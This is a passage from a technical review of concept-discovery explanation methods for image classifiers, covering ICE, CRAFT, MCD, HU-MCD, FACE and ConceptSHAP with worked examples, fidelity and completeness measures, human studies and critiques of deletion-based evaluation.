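The mean runs over the positions in the picture. PW contains one number per concept, which is the concept's importance in ICE. Multiplying this importance by the concept's average score in the picture gives its contribution to the logit. An ICE explanation lists the score, importance and contribution, so it covers single pictures as well as whole classes, whereas ACE covers only classes.

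ICE measures a concept's importance with the same derivative that TCAV uses. At this layer the derivative is constant, so it gives ICE the one fixed weight per concept that it needs. At earlier layers the derivative varies between pictures, and ICE has to use an average that may be wrong for a particular picture. Kůr and colleagues prove that three common ways to calculate a concept's contribution give identical results at the last grid. The three methods are adding the concept to an empty activation, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its score by the derivative. They also prove that the contributions at this grid plus b add up exactly to the logit of the reconstruction. At earlier layers, the three methods can disagree.

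The inverse step drops the residual. ICE multiplies the scores by P, which gives the reconstruction SP, and feeds this into the rest of the original network. Zhang and colleagues compare the result with the network's real output in two ways:

- Classification fidelity is the share of pictures for which the reconstruction leads to the same label. Higher is better.
- Regression fidelity is the total difference between the real and rebuilt scores, divided by the total size of the real scores. Despite the name it measures an error, so lower is better.

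### A worked example

In this example, a small network tells goldfinches from canaries. Its grid has one position and b is 0, to keep the arithmetic short. One photograph of a goldfinch gives the activation (3, 1, 2), the same as in the zebra network. The weights are different, with (2, −1, 1) for "goldfinch" and (1, 2, 0.9) for "canary". ICE has found two concepts, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which the analyst names "yellow plumage" and "twigs".

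The scores that bring the reconstruction closest to the activation are 2 and 2:

2 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 2)

The residual is (3, 1, 2) − (2, 2, 2) = (1, −1, 0). For "goldfinch", yellow plumage has importance 2 − 1 = 1 and twigs have importance 1. For "canary", yellow plumage has importance 1 + 2 = 3 and twigs have importance 0.9.

| | Goldfinch | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow plumage | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
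| Twigs | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Logit from the concepts alone | 4 | 7.8 |
| Residual | 3 | −1 |
| Network's logit | 7 | 6.8 |

The network narrowly predicts "goldfinch", but the concepts alone give "canary" by a wide margin. The reconstruction still looks good by NMF's standard, because its squared length is 12, which is 86% of the activation's (9 + 1 + 4 = 14).

The prediction flips because NMF makes the residual small without using the class weights. If the first two numbers usually rise and fall together in the pictures used for fitting, a single concept that combines them summarises them efficiently. But this network separates the two species mainly by weighing the first number against the second, and the combined concept loses that difference. An analyst who saw only the list would read that the network recognised a goldfinch by its yellow plumage, even though that concept favours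 "canary" three times as strongly.

ICE's measures would reveal the problem, since the labels differ and the relative error for "goldfinch" is 3/7, or 43%. The analyst could add the residual to the list as a third line worth 3, which would make the sum exact. Kumar and Ahuja object to this because the residual is uninterpretable and should not be part of what the user sees.

Kůr and colleagues prove that the error in a logit is at most the length of the residual times the length of the class weights. In the goldfinch example, this maximum is √2 × √6, or about 3.5, and the actual error is 3, so the example is close to a worst case. Real networks did much better in their tests. On ResNet-50, the error was about a tenth of the maximum at the layer ICE uses, partly because the residuals lay mostly in directions the classifier is not very sensitive to, and partly because errors at different positions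 cancelled out in the average. Even an error of a tenth of the maximum can change the label when two classes are nearly tied.

Kůr and colleagues also tested whether ICE's inverse step loses information contained in the concept scores. They fitted other rules for turning scores into logits, and the best reduced the error by only about 9%. Most of the information missing from the rebuilt prediction therefore seems to be missing from the scores too. They fitted their concepts to pictures from all classes at once, whereas ICE handles each class separately, so the figure may not apply exactly to ICE.

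### Fidelity on real networks

Zhang and colleagues ran ICE on two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the other on photographs of 200 bird species. They fitted a separate set of concepts for each class and varied the number of concepts per class from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. Fidelity generally improved with more concepts. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures and k-means the worst. NMF was close behind PCA, but the gap between them grew as the number of concepts rose.

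The gap grows because PCA keeps its existing directions when it adds a new one, whereas NMF refits all of them together. Running ICE with fifteen concepts instead of ten can therefore change the original ten.

The test was lenient in two ways. When comparing labels, Zhang and colleagues considered only the top five classes, so the reconstruction could not be assigned any of the other 995 ImageNet classes. The relative error covered only the correct class. In the goldfinch example, it would include the error of 3 for "goldfinch" but not the error of 1 for "canary". Kumar and Ahuja point out that concepts fitted to one class reconstruct pictures of other classes poorly, which a test restricted to the correct class can't detect.

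They also found a gap in ICE's fidelity measure. The reconstruction goes through the network's own final layer, so the calculation never uses the importances shown to the user. Replacing them with random numbers would leave the fidelity score exactly the same. ICE takes its importances straight from the weights, so this isn't a fault in its explanations, but the measure covers only part of what the user sees. On a common test that Kumar and Ahuja later devised, which uses the importances and all the classes, ICE usually identified the right class but reproduced the full set of outputs badly.

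Zhang and colleagues accept that some explanations will be wrong. For uses where that is unacceptable, they propose discarding the original final layers and deploying the approximate model itself. The contributions would then add up to the deployed model's logit, with no residual. Using the approximate model reduced accuracy by 2 to 5% with 30 or more concepts from NMF or PCA.

This trade-off is attractive where a wrong explanation does more harm than a few extra mistakes, but it has drawbacks besides lower accuracy. Thirty concepts make a long list, and participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues coped poorly with long lists. The proposal also makes only the last step exact, because a deep network still computes the scores from the pixels. Later models such as FaCT address this by building concepts into the network's computation.

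### Can people recognise the concepts?

Although PCA had better fidelity, Zhang and colleagues chose NMF because they expected people to understand its concepts better. They tested this with 157 participants recruited online.

Each participant saw a picture with one concept highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, and had to choose the one that matched. Five example pictures illustrated each candidate. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that. After five practice pictures came fifteen test pictures, all chosen so that the concept in question was strongly present. The researchers divided the participants into nine groups, one for each combination of technique and network:

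| Network and pictures | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF had the highest accuracy in every row, but not all the differences are statistically significant. These are the p-values after a correction for multiple comparisons:

| Network and pictures | NMF against k-means | NMF against PCA | K-means against PCA |
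|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.159 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 0.019 | below 0.001 | 0.754 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 1.00 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

NMF's advantage over PCA is large and consistent, but its advantage over clustering is significant only for Inception V3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NMF's concepts are at least as easy to interpret as clustering's. With about 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also didn't compare NMF directly with ACE, because the clustering groups saw concepts from ResNet-50's or Inception's own grids, without ACE's segments or its removal of outliers.

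Participants also described each concept in one or two words, and the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were. On the bird pictures, NMF and k-means tied, and both did significantly better than PCA. On ImageNet, the differences between techniques were not significant. Participants also didn't notice when they were doing badly. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, those who saw PCA's concepts were right half as often as those who saw NMF's, but the two groups reported similar confidence (78.3% and 77.7%). Kim and colleagues had found the same mismatch between confidence and accuracy with heatmaps.

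The task measures whether people can recognise a concept, not whether they learn anything about the network. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) make this criticism of the ICE and ACE studies in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, and designed a harder test. They generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, colour and the shape of the body's blocks also partly indicated which animal was shown, but the background did not. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time to measure what the trained network relied on. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of its predictions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Only the flips caused by the background had no consistent direction.

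Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw concepts from an adapted version of ICE. Another saw only a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confident the network was that each showed one animal or the other. The 71 people who saw the grid were right 80.8% of the time, while the 59 who saw concepts were right about 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only 18.6% of the concept group correctly judged the background irrelevant.

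A result below chance suggests that the explanations misled people. According to the written answers, one reason is that ICE shows a concept by highlighting a region, and when it highlights the whole animal, people can't tell whether the concept is the animal's colour, shape or posture. One participant complained that every picture had at least the entire animal highlighted.

Only part of this result counts against ICE, however. The network in this study had negative activations, so Sixt and colleagues used a factorisation without the non-negativity condition, which was supposed to make the concepts readable. They also took the concepts from the middle of the network, and the five they showed correlated only weakly with the logit (0.21 to 0.34). Using NMF would not remove the difficulty with overlapping attributes, because it comes from the highlighting and not from the factorisation.

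### Good fidelity with the wrong concepts

Running the explanation in reverse makes it possible to measure how much it loses. If the rebuilt logits are far from the real ones, the concepts have missed something the prediction depends on. Even if they are close, the network may still rely on something else, as it did in the ship example.

If each of the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50 activation were its own concept, the reconstruction and both fidelity scores would be perfect, but the explanation would only copy the activation. High fidelity is harder to achieve with ten concepts, and therefore more informative. However, the last layer uses only weighted sums of the activation, so any set of directions that preserves those sums will score equally well on fidelity.

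In a milder example from Fel and colleagues, a "grass" concept may be needed to reconstruct a network's activation for a photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn, although the network could recognise the dog without it. ICE can deal with this case, because a grass direction that has almost no effect on the class score has an importance near 0. Like TCAV, it can't deal with a direction that blends grass and fur. Editing the photographs could expose such a blend, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test their concepts this way.

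There is also a mathematical reason for caution. *A Provably Correct and Robust Algorithm for Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) notes that the same table can usually be split into non-negative factors in more than one way, so nobody can be certain that the factors found are the true sources of the data. Two photographs are enough to show what this means for an explanation. Suppose their activations are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the class weights are (2, −0.5). Here are two ways to explain the logit of the second photograph, which is 0.5:

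| Concepts | Scores | Importances | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 3 | 2 and −0.5 | 2 and −1.5 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 0 and 1 | 5.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |

Both sets of concepts are non-negative, reconstruct both photographs perfectly and have perfect fidelity. In the first explanation, the second concept counts strongly against the class, while in the second explanation, the only concept present counts slightly in favour. No measure that compares outputs can distinguish the two explanations, because the outputs are identical.

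The ambiguity disappears under certain conditions. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) and *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) both discuss one of these, separability, which in ICE's terms requires every concept to appear somewhere on its own. Researchers who analyse satellite images call this the pure-pixel assumption, because each material on the ground must fill at least one pixel by itself. If the example had two more photographs with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second set of concepts would need a negative score to reconstruct them, so only the first set would remain. The order and scale of the concepts could still vary, but this doesn't affect the contributions. Some uniqueness results need other conditions as well as separability, while later work has relaxed separability considerably.

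It is unclear whether activations in real networks meet these conditions. Each position in ResNet-50's last grid draws on a large part of the picture, so positions that contain only one concept may be rare. Fel and colleagues found that NMF produced similar concepts from different subsets of the pictures. This stability is somewhat reassuring, but a fitting procedure can return the same answer every time even when other answers would fit equally well.

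## CRAFT, MCD and FACE: three later discovery methods

CRAFT, MCD and FACE keep ICE's basic method, but each changes it to fix a different fault. CRAFT factorises image crops and replaces the derivative as the measure of importance, because a derivative can miss concepts that matter. MCD lets one concept span many directions, because a short list of single directions leaves out a lot. FACE fits the concepts to the network's predictions as well as its activations, because a close reconstruction of the activations can still lead to the wrong label, as in the goldfinch example.

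In their 2023 follow-up to CRAFT, Fel and colleagues describe the two steps of these methods as dictionary learning, which finds the concept directions, and attribution, which scores their importance. The steps are independent, so researchers can use one method's importance measure to rank another method's concepts.

### CRAFT: crops and sub-concepts

CRAFT starts with pictures that the network assigned to a class, correctly or not. Fel and colleagues include the misclassified pictures because they want to explain the network rather than the human labels, and leaving them out would hide the network's mistakes. CRAFT cuts the pictures into rectangular crops, enlarges each crop to fit the network's input, and averages its activation over the grid. Each crop supplies one row of the table that NMF splits into concepts, usually 25. CRAFT then shows the viewer the highest-scoring crops for each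 concept.

The crops are meant to fix a problem with ACE, whose irregular segments need filler around them that can influence the activation. Many recent networks are trained with crops, so a crop is a more normal input for them.

Fel and colleagues also criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. ICE's factorisation does not require this split, because it gives every position its own row and does not use where that row came from. The split could still happen if the activations themselves depend on position, as Nicolson and colleagues found with stripes.

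CRAFT's second change deals with concepts that are hard to understand. Towards the end of a network, the activations for one class become more alike, and several concepts can merge into one. When a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest for it, collects their activations at an earlier layer and factorises those into sub-concepts.

Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts with 73 volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. The volunteers had to find the odd one out among five crops. Sub-concepts raised accuracy from 61.1% to 67.0% among the non-experts (p = 0.043) and from 70.2% to 74.8% among the experts, though the experts' gain was not statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with the sub-concept or the broader concept, about three quarters of volunteers chose the sub-concept.

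People therefore find sub-concepts somewhat more coherent. But if the later layers merge them, as the method assumes, the final prediction may not depend on how they differ.

### Importance as a share of the variation

TCAV and ICE measure importance with a derivative, which describes only very small changes and tends to be noisy at layers far from the output. CRAFT makes large changes instead. It multiplies each concept score by its own random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs it through the rest of the network. After many repetitions, the importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

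Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | the other multipliers)] / Var(Y)

Y is the output, such as the class logit. The numerator is the variance of Y when only concept i varies and the others stay fixed, averaged over many settings of the others. The denominator is the variance of Y when all the concepts vary.

In the toy zebra network, stripes contributed 5.2 to the rebuilt logit and grass contributed −2. With multipliers m₁ and m₂, the logit is

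Y = 5.2m₁ − 2m₂

The variance of each term is proportional to the square of its contribution, which gives 27.04 for stripes and 4 for grass. The Sobol indices are 27.04/31.04 = 0.87 and 4/31.04 = 0.13. Grass counts against zebra, but its index is positive because a variance can't be negative.

Concepts can also interact. Suppose a network recognises a bicycle only when it detects wheels and a frame together, so that Y = m₁ × m₂. The total variance is 7/144. Varying one concept while holding the other fixed gives an average variance of 4/144, so each concept's index is 4/7, or about 0.57. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the full effect of the interaction.

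This measure fixes one fault of TCAV. In the earlier example, the network's logit stops rising once the stripes score passes 2, so the derivative there is 0. The Sobol index is still positive, because some of the multipliers push the score below 2 and lower the logit. But at the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum, the index is just a concept's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. ICE already gives these contributions, including their signs, which squaring removes.

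Fel and colleagues ranked the same concepts by Sobol index and by TCAV score, then removed the top concepts from the reconstruction, using 100,000 ImageNet images and five repetitions. The logit fell faster with the Sobol ranking, and also rose faster when they added concepts in that order. The result held for PCA and two other factorisation techniques.

The Sobol ranking is evidently better at predicting the effect of removing a concept. That is not very surprising, because both the index and the test measure how the output changes when concepts are weakened in the reconstruction. The result also provides little evidence about what the concepts are, since a direction that blends grass and fur could rank first and pass the test easily.

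The concepts CRAFT finds depend on what the network has learned. When Fel and colleagues ran it on a network with random weights, the concepts for "chain saw" mainly reflected the colours in the pictures and looked nothing like those from the trained network.

### Concept heatmaps and the human study

CRAFT can also show where in a picture a concept appears. An ordinary heatmap traces an output back to the pixels by calculating derivatives at every step. Concept scores are harder to trace because they come from a search for the best non-negative fit, not a formula. CRAFT therefore uses implicit differentiation, which relies on equations that hold at the best fit. The scores must still satisfy these equations when the activation changes slightly, and this requirement determines the derivative.

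In the goldfinch example, the score for yellow plumage is the average of the first two numbers in the activation, 3 and 1. Raising the 3 to 3.1 raises the score from 2 to 2.05, so the derivative is 0.5. Once CRAFT has these derivatives, any standard heatmap technique can draw a separate map for each concept.

Maps of this kind located "dirt" and "ski pants" in the astronaut photograph that the network labelled "shovel". These names are a person's interpretation of crops from other pictures. A direct test of the explanation would be to change the trousers or the ground in the photograph and run it through the network again.

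In the main human study, people tried to learn how a network behaves from five pictures shown with its predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without explanations. They did this three times. Fel and colleagues divided their accuracy by that of people who had never seen explanations, so a result above 1 means the explanations helped. Each concept method had 22 to 32 participants per scenario.

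| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

In the husky scenario, which involved a biased network, CRAFT helped a great deal. By the last session, participants who saw its explanations predicted 95.5% of the answers, compared with 62.9% for those who saw none. CRAFT also helped in the leaves scenario, which involved differences that non-experts can't normally see, but hardly more than the best heatmap. In the fox scenario, which involved complicated mistakes, no method helped, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than those who saw none.

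This is better evidence than recognising a concept, because the explanation has to be accurate about how the network behaves on new pictures. But it doesn't establish that the network uses those concepts, since a person looking for hulls would also predict most of the invented ship network's labels.

### Completeness: are the concepts enough?

A list can contain ten concepts with high importance and still leave out most of what the prediction depends on. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for the whole set. They train a mapping that turns the concept scores back into an activation, run this activation through the rest of the original network, and count how often the answer matches the correct label:

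completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of network − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network with 50 classes is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 2% of the time, and predictions made from the concepts are right 75% of the time. Completeness is then (0.75 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 0.83. The formula compares overall accuracy, not individual predictions. Two classifiers that are both right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of pictures, so even a completeness of 1 doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce the network's predictions.

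To divide completeness among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among the players. They call this ConceptSHAP. For a set of m concepts, the importance of concept i is

sᵢ = Σ [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)]

Here η is completeness, S is a set of concepts that excludes i, |S| is its size, and the sum runs over every such set. The formula considers every possible order of adding the concepts and averages how much concept i raises completeness when it is added.

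Suppose stripes alone give a completeness of 0.6, grass alone gives 0.3 and both give 0.7. Stripes add 0.6 if they come first and 0.4 if they come second, so their importance is the average, 0.5. Grass adds 0.3 or 0.1, so its importance is 0.2. The two importances add up to 0.7, the completeness of the pair. Yeh and colleagues show that only this rule meets that condition and three others: equivalent concepts get equal importance, a concept that never raises completeness gets 0, and if two completeness scores are added, each concept's importances under them are added too.

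Shapley values also assign importance to concepts that are useful only in combination. If a network answers "yes" only when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each is present half the time, knowing whether one is present doesn't help predict the answer. Completeness is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for both together, so each has an importance of 0.5. Unlike total Sobol indices, Shapley values divide the effect of a combination among its concepts instead of counting it in full for each one.

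Yeh and colleagues also search for a set of concepts with high completeness, while keeping the concepts distinct from one another and close to real image patches. In one experiment, they generated pictures with up to 15 shapes in random colours, and only five of the shapes determined the labels. People identified all five shapes from the concepts this method discovered, compared with an average of 3.0 from ACE's concepts, about 3.8 from clustering and 3.9 from PCA. Only eight people judged each method, but few tests of discovered concepts have such a clear right answer, because an accurate network had to use information about those five shapes.

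A second experiment used a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, for which four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. The researchers added phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. Direct criticism, such as "wasting my time", lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while praise such as "excellent" and "wonderful" raised it to 0.678. The phrases therefore affect the output, although direct criticism would probably lower the score from any competent classifier of reviews.

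A milder negative concept had a higher ConceptSHAP importance than direct criticism (0.306 compared with 0.280). Direct criticism lowered the prediction most, while the milder concept lowered it only to 0.364. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milder concept helps to detect weakly negative reviews. A concept's value for recovering the right labels is therefore different from the size of its effect on the output.

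Completeness can also be high for a concept that the network doesn't use. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) analyses the simplest case, one yes-or-no concept and a network with two possible answers. In this case, the main part of the score depends only on how often each answer occurs with and without the concept. If the invented ship network answers "ship" for 95% of pictures with hulls and 5% of those without, knowing whether a picture has a hull is enough to recover 95% of its answers.

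The trained mapping is also a problem. In the experiments, it was a small neural network with 500 hidden units, which may use patterns in the concept scores that no reader of the explanation would see. Kumar and Ahuja's later test, SURF, does not allow such extra trained parts.

### MCD: concepts with many directions

In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) avoid the trained mapping by calculating completeness from the network's own weights. They also argue that a concept can be a subspace, such as a plane, rather than a single direction. A subspace contains every combination of several directions. For example, a wheel may look different from the side and from the front, and one direction might not cover both views.

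The method has three steps:

1. A technique called sparse subspace clustering tries to write each activation as a combination of as few other activations as possible. Activations that can stand in for one another in this way go into the same group.
2. PCA finds the main directions within each group, and these directions span the concept. Different concepts can have different numbers of directions.
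3. Everything at right angles to all the concepts becomes one further part, the orthogonal complement.

Every activation then splits uniquely into a part for each concept and a part for the complement. At the last layer, multiplying each part by the class weights gives its contribution to the logit, and these contributions plus the constant b equal the logit exactly.

The goldfinch example shows the difference. The activation was (3, 1, 2) and the class weights were (2, −1, 1). If plumage and twigs remain single directions, the complement is the residual that ICE dropped. If plumage is instead the plane formed by the first two numbers, it includes that residual:

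| | Plumage as one direction | Plumage as a plane |
|---|---|---|
| Plumage | 2 | 5 |
| Twigs | 2 | 2 |
| Complement | 3 | 0 |
| Goldfinch logit | 7 | 7 |
| Completeness | 0.25 | 1 |

MCD's completeness score, in the last row, is the share of the weights' squared length that lies within the concepts:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w is the vector of class weights and w⊥ is its part in the complement. In the first version, |w|² is 6 and |w⊥|² is 4.5, which gives 0.25. The two concepts reconstructed 86% of the squared length of the activation but cover only a quarter of what the classifier responds to. The score is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't account for how often each direction occurs in real pictures, so a rare direction counts as much as a common one.

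With a plane, however, a concept that is equally present in two pictures can count for the class in one and against it in the other, and the reader can't tell why from the concept's name. MCD measures how strongly a concept is present by the length of its part of the activation. A photograph with the activation (1, 3, 2) therefore has just as much "plumage" as the goldfinch, but "plumage" contributes 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 instead of 5.

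On real networks, the trade-off is large. For ten ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5, while PCA needed 146.7 directions. But each MCD concept contained about 44 directions, roughly 210 in all, so MCD's explanation is shorter only because it groups directions. Half of the weights' squared length also remained in the complement.

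The result depends heavily on the network. Five concepts gave a completeness of 0.49 for this version of ResNet-50 and 0.89 for the original version, which has the same architecture.

Vielhaben and colleagues also removed each concept's regions from the pictures, starting with the most relevant concept, and used a program to fill the gaps by extending the surroundings. Removing MCD's regions lowered accuracy faster than removing those from ACE or from a version of MCD that used k-means. The researchers point out that a method could do even better on this test by putting the whole object into one concept, which would explain nothing. PCA came close to this, since removing its first concept had nearly all the effect.

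In MCD, the contributions add up exactly to the logit for any set of subspaces, even random ones, because the complement makes up the difference. The MCD paper says the concepts are "guaranteed" to relate to the model because of this sum. But the sum shows only that the explanation accounts for the whole logit, not that the network treats each subspace as a unit.

### HU-MCD: segments that people can recognise

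MCD's concepts can be hard to tell apart, and its grid-shaped heatmaps often cut across objects. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tried to fix these problems with HU-MCD. It uses the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects and their parts in photographs, to divide 400 pictures of each class into segments. It then groups the segments by their activations and otherwise follows MCD.

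The segments have irregular outlines, as in ACE, but HU-MCD doesn't put filler around them. It passes a mask through the network along with the picture, so each layer after the first ignores values that depend only on the masked area. The first layer still processes a thin border around the segment, because without it the outline of something like a tyre could disappear.

The researchers gave 41 people a matching task like the one in the ICE study, except that participants could choose up to three of the five concepts or none.

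| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people called recognisable | Recognisable, with a description of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 61.0% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 37.8% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% | 38.4% |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but often described several of them the same way. HU-MCD did significantly better than both other methods on every measure. It also did better when the researchers hid the most relevant segments from the network, and when they started with a hidden picture and revealed those segments one by one, although MCD came close in the second test.

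Grobrügge and colleagues plausibly attribute the improvement to the segmentation program having been trained on outlines that people annotated. But this also means that the boundaries between concepts come partly from people rather than from the network. In the deletion and insertion tests, hiding or revealing these regions affected the prediction, but this would also happen if the network used only some property of a region, such as its texture. One concept that HU-MCD found for "tailed frog" was human hands. This could be a valuable clue to a spurious association, but people's ability to recognise hands doesn't show how much the network relies on them.

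### FACE: concepts fitted to the predictions

Standard NMF ignores the classifier when it looks for concepts. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, keep CRAFT's crops, its Sobol indices and its 25 concepts, but add a term to what the factorisation minimises:

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(p ‖ q)

A is the table of activations, and UWᵀ is its reconstruction from the concept scores U and the concept directions W. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term compares p, the class probabilities the network calculates from the real activations, with q, the probabilities it calculates from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is 0 when p and q are equal and grows as they differ. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

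The network gives goldfinch a probability of 55% for the goldfinch photograph, but only 2% for the reconstruction from yellow plumage and twigs. The KL term is about 1.42. FACE can reduce it by changing the plumage direction, even if this makes some reconstructed activations less accurate. A standard inequality limits the total difference between the two sets of probabilities to √(2 × KL), which is 1.69 here. The actual difference is 1.06.

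The fault occurs in practice. Bhusal and colleagues took pictures that the network ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced its activations with reconstructions from CRAFT or FACE. With CRAFT's reconstructions, the network still classified only 40% of the "train" pictures correctly, while with FACE's it classified every picture correctly in all the classes tested.

The main comparison used ImageNet, photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, and portraits of celebrities from CelebA. The deletion score is higher when accuracy falls faster as the most important concepts disappear from the reconstruction. The insertion score is higher when accuracy recovers faster as they return. Sparsity is higher when a few concepts have most of the importance. These are the results for ResNet-34:

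| Pictures | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.484 | 0.908 | 0.537 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.752 | 0.932 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.891 | 0.969 | 0.895 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.632 | 0.883 | 0.623 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.874 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.894 | 0.971 | 0.947 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.365 | 0.910 | 0.662 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.604 | 0.953 | 0.901 |
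| CelebA | FACE | 0.635 | 0.971 | 0.928 |

FACE also had the best scores on a second network, MobileNetV2. On CelebA, its lead over CRAFT was small compared with the variation between runs.

It is less clear that the added term explains these gains. On ImageNet, FACE's KL divergence was only slightly lower than CRAFT's (0.220 versus 0.240), but its deletion score was much higher. On CelebA, the divergence fell much further, from 0.110 to 0.021, but the deletion score barely rose. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that removing concepts has less effect on CelebA because the network has only four classes.

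Their results for different values of λ raise a further doubt about whether the divergence term explains FACE's advantage on ImageNet. They report that a weight of 10⁻⁵ is enough to improve deletion and insertion there. But an appendix gives the same average divergence, 0.302, for 10⁻⁵ and for 10⁻²⁵, a weight so small that the term should have no effect. The divergence was higher at every larger weight listed, although a heavier penalty ought to reduce it. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of matching 1,000 probabilities at once. FACE also uses a different fitting procedure from CRAFT, which may account for some of its advantage on ImageNet. On CelebA, where they used a weight of 10⁵, the term is more likely to explain the advantage.

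There is no human study of FACE, and Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that the added term might make concepts easier or harder to understand. In their "grey hair" example, CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features, and they conclude that the network relies on facial features. FACE's better scores don't establish this, because a direction that mixed faces with grey hair could reproduce the predictions just as well. Recolouring the hair while leaving the face unchanged would test this more directly.

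## SURF: seven discovery methods put to one test

Each discovery method's developers tested its faithfulness, usually with good results. But Kumar and Ahuja, who presented their study at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, found that every paper had introduced its own measure and that nobody had compared the measures with each other.

| Method | What the researchers did | What they measured |
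|---|---|---|
| ACE | Painted the concept's pixels grey | Accuracy |
| MCD | Filled in the concept's pixels from their surroundings | Accuracy |
| HU-MCD | Masked the concept's pixels | Accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | Painted the concept's pixels grey | Number of classes with an accuracy loss above 80% |
| CDISCO, second test | Set the network's weights for the concept to zero | Accuracy |
| CRAFT | Set the concept score to zero | Logit of the class |
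| ICE | Rebuilt the activation from the concepts | Logit of the correct class, and agreement on the label |
| ConceptSHAP | Rebuilt the activation with a trained mapping | Accuracy relative to the network's |

CDISCO finds concepts with singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA, and uses derivatives to score their importance. ConceptSHAP here means the whole method of Yeh and colleagues, including their search for concepts.

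### Deleting concepts

ACE, MCD, HU-MCD, CDISCO and CRAFT rely on deletion tests, which remove the most important concepts and measure how quickly the model's output falls. A faster fall is supposed to mean a more faithful explanation. Kumar and Ahuja consider these tests unreliable for two reasons.

One problem is that it is unclear how to delete a concept. Deletion should remove the concept completely and leave the others unchanged. Painting a car's wheel grey leaves a grey disc, which the network may still treat as a wheel, and the paint may also cover part of the bumper. Setting a concept score to zero is tidier, but it can also affect other concepts whose directions overlap with the deleted one. Averaging the output over the realistic values a concept could take would be more accurate, but it takes a lot of computation.

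The other reason is that deletion can produce pictures or activations that the network never receives in normal use. The network may respond to these unpredictably, so accuracy may drop because the input is unusual and not because the concept is missing. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploited this weakness in heatmap-style explanations by changing a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. This was enough to hide the model's reliance on features it shouldn't have used.

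The second objection is weaker against CRAFT's test when the concepts come from the last layer. Only a weighted sum follows that layer, so removing a concept changes the logit by exactly the concept's contribution, however unusual the resulting activation is. But the test has another weakness there, because it starts from the reconstruction and leaves out the residual. In the goldfinch example, deleting yellow plumage and twigs lowers the rebuilt logit from 4 to 0, so the explanation looks successful even though the network's real logit was 7.

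### Rebuilding the output

ICE and ConceptSHAP use a surrogate, a rule that predicts the network's output from the explanation. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over many inputs. The approach is common elsewhere in explainable AI, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists 34 works that use it.

The result depends on the choice of surrogate and on how one measures the difference. Kumar and Ahuja make three demands:

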